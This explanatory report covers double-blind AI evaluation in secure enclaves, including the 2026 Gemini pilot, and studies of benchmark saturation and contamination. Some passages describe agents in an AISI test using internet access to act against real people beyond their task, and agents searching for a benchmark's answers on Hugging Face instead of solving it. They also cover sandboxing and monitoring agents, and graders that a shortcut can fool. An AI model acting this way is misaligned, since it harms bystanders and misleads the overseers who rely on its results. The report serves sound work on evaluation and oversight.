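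P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

An evaluator that wants to run the model on its own machines needs the weights, which the developer may want to keep private. The developer does not need to read the evaluator's questions, but it may want to check that the evaluator keeps to the agreed limits, and watching the evaluator at work would reveal the questions.

Evaluators may want to hide their methods too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when an outside test is happening.

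The usual compromise is a no-logging agreement, in which the developer promises not to store the prompts. Isaac and colleagues say that such agreements have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential. Bucknall and colleagues object that evaluators may be unable to verify that developers keep the promise, and that it is unclear whether developers offer them the "zero data retention" service that some business customers get. Evaluators also have little bargaining power, because the tests are voluntary. When Anthropic insisted on keeping prompts for Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, evaluators had to accept this or withhold their questions. A developer may also break its promise by accident, for example if an engineer forgets to switch off a log and its contents end up in training data.

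### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, using a temporary key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. If an employee of the cloud company copied the memory, the copy would be unreadable. As Anthropic explains in a paper on running models this way, enclaves also disable debugging tools, which programmers could otherwise use to pause a program and look at its data.

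Encryption is of little use if the program inside the enclave sends the data to someone else. The user therefore needs to know which program is running, and remote attestation provides evidence of this. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character changes the hash.

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures. As the enclave starts, it records a hash of each layer of software, from the basic start-up code to the application. Before sharing any data, the user sends the enclave a new random number, and the enclave returns a signed report containing that number and the hashes. The number proves that the report is new, and the user compares the hashes with those of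 the software both sides agreed on. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype for private chat with a similar check of both the main processor and the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model.

A matching hash shows that the software is the expected version, but not what that version does. To find out, someone has to read the source code, build the program from it and check that its hash matches. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces an identical file.

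Enclaves reduce the need for trust without removing it. Trask and colleagues write that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to work together to defeat the protection, and assume that the two have too little to gain from doing so.

### Hiding two secrets in one machine

An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the cloud company, but a double-blind test also has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short program that reads both balances, outputs who has more and then deletes everything. Each checks the attestation report before entering their balance.

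This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. In an AI test, though, the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for grading the answers may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose that each side show the other most of its code and black out the sensitive parts. A tool then checks that the hidden parts use only functions on an approved list, which would allow adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. The evaluator can be fairly confident that the hidden code won't send the questions anywhere, even without knowing how the model works.

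Even without network access, hidden code could disguise the questions as part of the model's answers. The developer gains nothing from this if only the evaluator receives the answers.

The non-profit OpenMined had tried an earlier version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The evaluators could see the model's architecture but not its weights. The trial tested the procedure, but because neither the model nor the data was secret, it did not test whether two organisations would trust the procedure with anything valuable.

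### What each party supplied and approved

In the 2026 pilot, Google DeepMind supplied the small, inexpensive model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the code to run it. Google Cloud supplied the enclave, on a machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 GPU. OpenMined supplied PySyft, the open-source software that handles the exchange of code, data and approvals.

The prompts for the first test came from AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons made to test models for harmful answers. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. The pilot drew on a reserve of prompts that, according to Trask and colleagues, no model had processed. These prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

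The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran this test. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the institute as a think tank that promotes outside audits of the most capable AI systems and runs pilot projects. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model on its own private prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

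1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test and prepare their code, weights and prompts.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party no special power except to switch it off.
3. Both request an attestation report and check the hashes.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions, such as a fake model or invented prompts, to write their code against.
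5. They upload the real material to the enclave through encrypted connections.
6. Each reviews the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out, and approves it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

AVERI encrypted the AILuminate prompts before the test, and its staff decrypted and judged the model's answers afterwards. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

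The pilot did not fully follow the plan for checking code. Google's software for running Gemini uses proprietary components, and rewriting it with open ones would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code, and the tool could not check all of it against the approved list. Google told AVERI this beforehand, and AVERI accepted it.

### Results, cost and delay

Trask and colleagues do not give the number of prompts, the model's scores or the cost of the run. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations could agree to such a test and complete it, but outsiders cannot use it to judge how safe Gemini is. Even if the scores were public, readers would need the number of prompts to work out the margin of error. If a model gave harmful answers to 10% of the prompts, the margin would be about 6 percentage points with 100 prompts and 2 points with 1,000.

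Trask and colleagues say that the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing work, but they take this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article. More recently, Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, measured the slowdown on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the enclave slowed the model by 6.7% in normal use and by 33.4% when evaluators attached tools that record the model's internal activity. The main cause of the slowdown is the encryption of traffic between the processor and the GPUs, which communicate far more often when these tools are attached. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used, though the 33.4% result is unfavourable to that service.

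The human steps cause more delay than the encryption does. In the 2024 trial, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Only 71 seconds of that, or about 4%, were spent moving the files and running the model. The 2026 report also identifies legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle, but does not say how long they took.

### How much the evaluators still had to trust Google

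An enclave is meant to protect its users even from a cloud company that wants to spy on them, as long as that company does not collude with the chip's manufacturer. This protection mattered more than usual in the pilot because Google, which was not supposed to see the prompts, was both the cloud company and the model's developer. But Google also ran the service that signed and verified the attestation reports. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google.

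They also acknowledge that outsiders cannot exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system, even though its source code is public, because each build includes a secret signing key. Evaluators can compare the system's hash with a published value but cannot reproduce that value themselves.

The uninspected code is probably the most serious weakness. Attestation can confirm which version of Google's software the enclave is running, but not that this version keeps the prompts secret. There is no evidence that Google tried to obtain them. The arrangement protects well against accidents, such as prompts being left in a server log, because they never pass through Google's usual service. It offers less protection against a company that tries to steal them.

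The hardware may have faults too. In *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI*, the security firm CENSUS examined the same combination of Intel and Nvidia chips on Google Cloud. It found that the basic protections worked as intended, but that some security problems needed fixing. Earlier enclaves had more serious weaknesses. Researchers extracted data from some of them by measuring side effects of the chip's work or by deliberately causing errors in it.

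Some of these problems have known remedies. The 2024 trial used Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither Anthropic nor the evaluators. If Google had also used a third party's cloud, it would not have been both developer and host, but it would have had to put Gemini's weights on a competitor's machines. Replacing the proprietary components would take more engineering but would remove the need to trust code that nobody outside Google has read.

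Hiding the prompts also doesn't stop a developer from supplying an unusually cautious version of its model. A hash of the weights would let an evaluator confirm that two tests used the same model, but not that customers get that model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that cryptography may eventually allow this check too.

### Contracts, intermediaries and hashmarks

The enclave is worth the effort only if it is better than simpler arrangements. One such arrangement is to give both the questions and the weights to a neutral intermediary, which runs the test and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control and both sides have to find an intermediary they trust.

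Another defence is the hashmark, which Bricman proposed in a 2023 paper that Bucknall and colleagues cite. The benchmark's creator publishes the questions but replaces each answer with its hash. To grade a model, an evaluator hashes its answer and compares the result with the published hash. Because a hash has no key, an agent that finds the file cannot decrypt the answers as it might decrypt an encrypted archive.

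It can still guess the answer by hashing every candidate, which a computer can do almost instantly if the answer is a whole number below one million. The creator can slow this down by choosing a slow hashing method. At one second per guess, trying all million candidates would take one processor 11.6 days, but a thousand processors would need about 17 minutes.

| Arrangement | Who can see the questions | Who holds the weights | What the evaluator has to trust |
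|---|---|---|---|
| No-logging agreement | The developer, while the model runs | The developer | The developer's promise and its systems |
| Handing over the weights | The evaluator | Both | Mainly its own security |
| Neutral intermediary | The evaluator and the intermediary | The developer and the intermediary | The intermediary |
| Hashmark | Everyone | The developer | That nobody guesses the answers or trains on the questions |
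| Enclave, as in the pilot | The evaluator, if the protection holds | The developer | The chips, the host and any code it cannot inspect |

Hashmarks suit questions with one short, exact answer. They would not work for AILuminate, where a model can refuse a harmful request in many acceptable ways. Another weakness is that developers can practise on the questions, as they can when only FrontierMath's solutions are withheld.

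A no-logging agreement remains the most flexible choice because it can cover the developer's largest model and any kind of task, with no extra computing. It is reasonable for a test whose questions the evaluator will soon replace. An enclave is more useful for questions that are expensive to write, dangerous to publish or meant for many future models. Even with an enclave, the two sides need a legal agreement before they start.

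### What the prompts could measure

The enclave can keep the prompts from leaking during the test, but it cannot undo an earlier leak. The assurance that nobody had already leaked the AILuminate prompts comes from MLCommons' records and from confidentiality agreements with the suppliers who wrote them. A developer can also train on the 12,000 public practice prompts, which may make the model safer in general or only better at refusing requests that look like AILuminate's.

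Secret prompts can also be flawed. MLCommons warns that a good result on AILuminate does not mean a model is safe, that experts invented the prompts rather than collecting them from real users, and that results vary considerably. Google cannot point out faults in prompts it has never seen, whereas OpenAI's access to FrontierMath helped to expose errors in that benchmark. After an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that secrecy has this drawback, but argue that evaluators could get much of the same benefit from more information about the model. They suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators to keep up standards.

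The choice of model limits the result as well. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, so the model was more than a year old when Google announced the pilot. It also fitted on a single GPU. Pour Demain's test shows that an enclave can run a much larger model on eight GPUs, but the largest models may need many machines, which Trask and colleagues plan to try next. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could then reveal details of the model's design.

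### Agents with tools and network access

AILuminate's prompts require only a written answer, so the whole test could take place inside the enclave. An agent also needs an environment to work in. For a coding test without internet access, the evaluator could put the repository, the tools and the hidden tests into the enclave with the model, but the developer would then have much more software to review. The agent would also write and run programs that nobody could approve beforehand, so both sides would have to approve a sandbox (a closed environment for running untrusted programs) and rely on it to contain them.

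Web access is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because the approved list excludes the network functions that a browser needs. Even if the two sides made an exception, the agent's searches would reveal parts of the task. In a test of Gemini with Google's search engine, those searches would go to Google, which was not supposed to see the task. The evaluator could instead store a fixed collection of web pages in the enclave, much as Wang and colleagues suggested for research agents, with the same loss of realism.

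An agent with network access can also do harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which agents used the internet to take action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. In a double-blind test, the developer could not monitor the agent without seeing the tasks, so it would have to rely on the evaluator to do so.

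Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help with highly capable models. If a model altered its weights or its sandbox, the hashes would no longer match and the enclave would stop. That might catch tampering with the software, but it would not have prevented what happened at AISI, because an agent that misuses a permitted network connection does not change the software that the hashes cover.

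Grading could also leak the tasks. AVERI's staff judged the pilot's answers themselves, but agent tests produce long transcripts, and CAISI already has too many for people to read. If an evaluator sent the transcripts to a hosted model for review, that model's provider would receive the tasks. To avoid this, the reviewing model would also have to run in an enclave or on the evaluator's own computers.

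## A 2026 study of whether private benchmarks last longer

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and did not find that private ones kept separating the best models for longer than public ones. This is evidence that secrecy alone doesn't keep a benchmark useful. It is much weaker evidence about contamination, because a benchmark also saturates when models really get better at its tasks.

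### How the study measured saturation

The researchers took text-based benchmarks from the technical reports of major AI developers and added others from a search of highly cited papers. Most are sets of questions, such as GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam. Only four clearly test agents: SWE-bench, two versions of Terminal-Bench, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, its size and whether the questions and answers were public.

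Akhtar and Reuel call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level achievable in practice. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. It divides the gap by the standard error (SE) of the difference between them:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

If the five models score the same, S is 1. It falls towards 0 as the gap grows. On Math-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3 came first with 99.2% and Claude Opus 4 fifth with 98.2%. The study puts the standard error at 3.4 points, so R is about 0.3 and S is 0.92. The researchers give these examples:

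| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | Very high |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | Very high |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | High |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Low |

The standard errors are much larger than usual. The one for Math-500 matches a calculation that treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n independent ones, which is about 22 in this case. Some allowance of this kind is reasonable, since questions resemble one another and leaderboards run models in different ways, but the choice greatly affects the index. If all 500 questions were counted as independent, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index would be 0.14, so the same scores would indicate low saturation.

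The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, yet it has the highest index in the table, even though the top models score only about 79%. The researchers call this stagnation: models cluster below the ceiling, and a later advance may separate them again. They cite the first version of ARC-AGI as a benchmark that recovered this way.

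By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, counts 14 in the "very high" group. It concludes that the pattern weakens inferences from small score differences but does not prove that a benchmark is invalid.

### Private test data in the results

To separate the influence of each property, the researchers fitted a Bayesian regression that predicted the index from most of them at once. Older benchmarks were more saturated and larger ones less so. After accounting for these and other properties, the researchers found no reliable association between saturation and whether the test data was public or private, whether answers were open-ended, or whether questions were templated. "Templated" here means repetitive wording such as "What is the capital of ...?", not the use of a generator like AndroidWorld's.

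The regression fits the 60 benchmarks closely, with an R² of 0.884 ± 0.012, where 1 is a perfect fit. However, a close fit is easy to get with so few benchmarks and so many properties, and it does not show how well the regression would predict other benchmarks. Part of the effect of test size is also built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap.

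A failure to find an association leaves room for a real one. Suppose that 10 of the 60 benchmarks were private and that the index had a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups. The difference between the two averages would have to exceed

1.96 × 0.3 × √(1/10 + 1/50) ≈ 0.20

to be significant at the 5% level. That is nearly the distance between LiveCodeBench and TruthfulQA in the table, so private data could extend a benchmark's life noticeably without the study detecting it.

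Wrong labels make a difference even harder to find. If 3 of 10 supposedly private benchmarks were really public, a true difference of 0.20 would shrink to about 0.14. In June 2026, Florian Brand reanalysed the study and found mislabelled data, but reached the same result. Brand objected, among other things, that Terminal-Bench is not private. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Terminal-Bench*, an entry in a database of benchmark results, supports this, since it lists an open-source licence and publicly released results for each task. However, correcting labels does not enlarge the sample or change what the index measures.

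### Saturation with and without a leak

Contamination can cause saturation. If every model remembers a share m of the tasks, the gap between two models with true skills s₁ and s₂ shrinks to

(1 − m)(s₁ − s₂)

A leak of 30% therefore turns a 10-point gap into a 7-point one. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that a question models have seen does less to distinguish between them, so the useful information is concentrated in the few hard questions that have not leaked.

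But models can also bunch together because they have all become good at the tasks. Imagine two equally difficult tests of 1,000 questions, one sealed and one public, where every model remembers 30% of the public questions. The study's formula, with the standard error calculated as for Math-500, would give these values:

| True skill of first and fifth models | Index, sealed test | Index, public test |
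|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 97% and 95% | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The leak raises the index considerably when the models are weak. Once they are strong, both tests look saturated and the difference nearly disappears, although the public test is still as contaminated. A researcher who looked only at the second row might conclude that sealing had achieved nothing.

An uneven leak can make a benchmark look less saturated. If five models all have a true skill of 80%, the index is 1. If one of them has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions, it scores 84% and the index falls to 0.84. The benchmark then appears to separate the models better, but the four-point gap comes entirely from the leak.

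FrontierMath shows why a high index would be weak evidence of leaks. Its hardest level is now saturated, but the best models also solve nearly all the problems that Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI, and leaked solutions can't easily explain that. The study's scores come from 2025, before most of this progress.

Akhtar and Reuel attribute the effect of age to "cumulative exposure", meaning that developers optimise repeatedly against the same test. That may be right, but models have also had longer to improve since an older test was written. A test from 2019 only had to be hard for the models of 2019. The data cannot separate the two explanations, because models improve as each benchmark ages. The researchers describe saturation as neutral, and as a sign of progress when it reflects mastery of a well-designed test.

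They also say that private test sets offer no protection "once distributional characteristics become known", meaning once developers know what kind of questions to expect. ARC-AGI's history makes this plausible, since developers could practise on puzzles similar to the hidden ones. However, the study did not test this interpretation of its result, because the listed properties do not include how much developers knew about each hidden set.

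Other differences between public and private benchmarks could hide an effect in either direction:

- **Age.** If benchmark authors have turned to private data only recently, private benchmarks will look less saturated simply because they are young. The regression adjusts for age, but 60 benchmarks allow only a rough adjustment.
- **Difficulty.** FrontierMath was both private and extremely hard when it began. Its low early scores do not show which of the two kept it useful.
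- **Popularity.** Authors may take the trouble to hide a test because they expect developers to compete on it. Those tests then attract the most effort to beat them.

The study adjusted for citations and other signs of adoption, which lost their importance once it accounted for age. Difficulty is harder to adjust for because the scores that would measure it also determine saturation.

Public and private benchmarks do differ on another measure, the gap between open and closed models. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* uses about 110 data points to compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed models. The open models were roughly 8–10 months behind on eight private benchmarks, but only 4–6 months behind on nine public ones. The saturation index would not show this difference, because it uses only the top five scores, regardless of which models earned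 them. Open models may gain more from exposure to public tests, or the private benchmarks may test skills at which open models are weaker. With so few benchmarks, a different selection could also change the figures.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

A better test would split one benchmark at random. Researchers would write all the tasks together, publish half and seal the rest, then test models trained before and after publication on both halves. The random split would make the halves about equally difficult, and the older models would provide a baseline, as in PARAMETR-Bench.

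Suppose the older models average 50% on the public half and 48% on the sealed half, and the newer ones 85% and 75%. Exposure to the published tasks cannot explain the 27-point rise on the sealed half. The gap between the halves has grown from 2 points to 10, so exposure probably added about 8 points to the public score. Practice on similar tasks would raise scores on both halves, so detecting its effect would also require a third set, made up of a kind of task that nobody had published. Repeating this for dozens of benchmarks would show whether sealing generally delays saturation, and by how long.

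*MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well agents use real software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Most models did better on the public tasks, and the gap (public score minus private score) ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points. It averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source ones. For a model scoring near 60%, chance would typically move the gap by about 3 points, so the largest gaps are unlikely to be due to chance alone. But nearly all the models share the gap, which suggests that the public tasks are easier. The differences between companies are more interesting, but *MCP-Atlas* treats even these as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination.

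*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, found almost no difference between results on its public and private halves. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two halves had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public half. This is a useful baseline for checking later models, but the public half may not remain sound, since models trained after publication have more opportunity to learn it.

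### What outsiders can do with an open benchmark

Even if sealing extends a benchmark's life, it has scientific drawbacks. In the Hugging Face guide *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2026) argue that private methods, code and data are harder for others to examine or build on. Existing tasks and tools also give benchmark authors a starting point, leaving them more time for the subject matter and for checking the grader. Hugging Face hosts open models and data, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the guide demonstrates it well.

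*Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of the guide, describes a test of a public task in which an agent analyses graphene, a form of carbon, by fitting curves to the peaks in a spectrum of scattered light. The guide's team wrote a script that skipped the fitting and read off the height of each peak. The script got the expected ratio right in all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The team added a check on the fitted values.

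The researchers also published the records of their test runs. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times. In 11 of those cases it produced no results file, and the other two failures came from a bad fit. A reader who saw only the score would probably have concluded that the model was poor at analysing spectra, when most of its failures came from not delivering an answer.

Openness helps people catch faulty tests, as it did with SWE-bench Verified, and lets users report problems. Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks for version 4.0 after users reported problems and others turned up in its own runs. It removed eight others, two because their solutions had become public and two because the latest models solved them every time.

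Outsiders can also check a published result on an open benchmark by rerunning the agent, which only the keeper can do on a sealed one. Two research teams reran the FinalRun agent on AndroidWorld and got scores far below the 97.4% that its developers reported. The Hugging Face guide cites another example, from Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which auditors kept the same OpenAI model but replaced the software that ran it as an agent. Accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points, though more time per task narrowed the difference.

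Research on contamination depends on open tasks and logs. Chen and colleagues could disguise the tasks in SWE-bench Verified only because they had the code and tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) describes 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. An AI-assisted search of the logs found agents looking for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. The project released all the logs so that others could study them without paying for the runs again.

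### Recovering some of the benefits under secrecy

The owner of a private benchmark can keep the tasks secret and still publish much of the rest. *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes running six open models on a private benchmark from Google and links to the published code for doing so. Outsiders can check such code for mistakes without seeing the questions. The Hugging Face guide similarly gives separate advice on what to publish and what to protect for the tasks, environment, grader, records and results.

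Keepers can also publish which models solved which tasks, identifying the tasks only by number. The Stanford database does this for an open benchmark, with 80,924 results on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. It includes a Rasch model fitted to these results, in which the chance of success depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. A task that weak models pass and strong ones fail does not fit this pattern and may have a faulty grader. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that researchers statistically screened thousands of test items and found up to one in twenty invalid. Such a screen can flag a suspicious task in a sealed set, but someone still has to read the task to find out what is wrong.

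That person could be an outside auditor who agrees to keep the tasks confidential. An audit would probably have been worthwhile for FrontierMath, since Epoch AI eventually corrected or removed 42% of its problems. An auditor could also run the checks that Steunebrink (2026) recommends for new benchmarks in *How to Create a Benchmark*, such as testing the grader with control submissions whose correct result is known. The auditor needs to be free of the conflicts of interest that affected FrontierMath. Readers would still have to trust the auditor's report, but they would no longer rely only on the keeper's word.

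Released samples let anyone judge the quality of the tasks, provided the keeper chooses them at random, but they give only limited assurance. If 24 of 100 tasks are public and reviewers find no faults in them, as many as 10 of the other 76 could still be faulty. With 10 faulty tasks among the 100, a random sample of 24 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. If the keeper released the best tasks instead, even this estimate would be too optimistic.

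Publishing retired tasks shows outsiders the most, because they can examine the tests behind old scores. If the keeper had published a hash of each task at the start, outsiders could also confirm that nobody had altered it. But any corrections would come late, perhaps after companies or governments had relied on the scores. The retired tasks would also show developers what kind of task to expect next, which is how Akhtar and Reuel think private test sets lose their protection.
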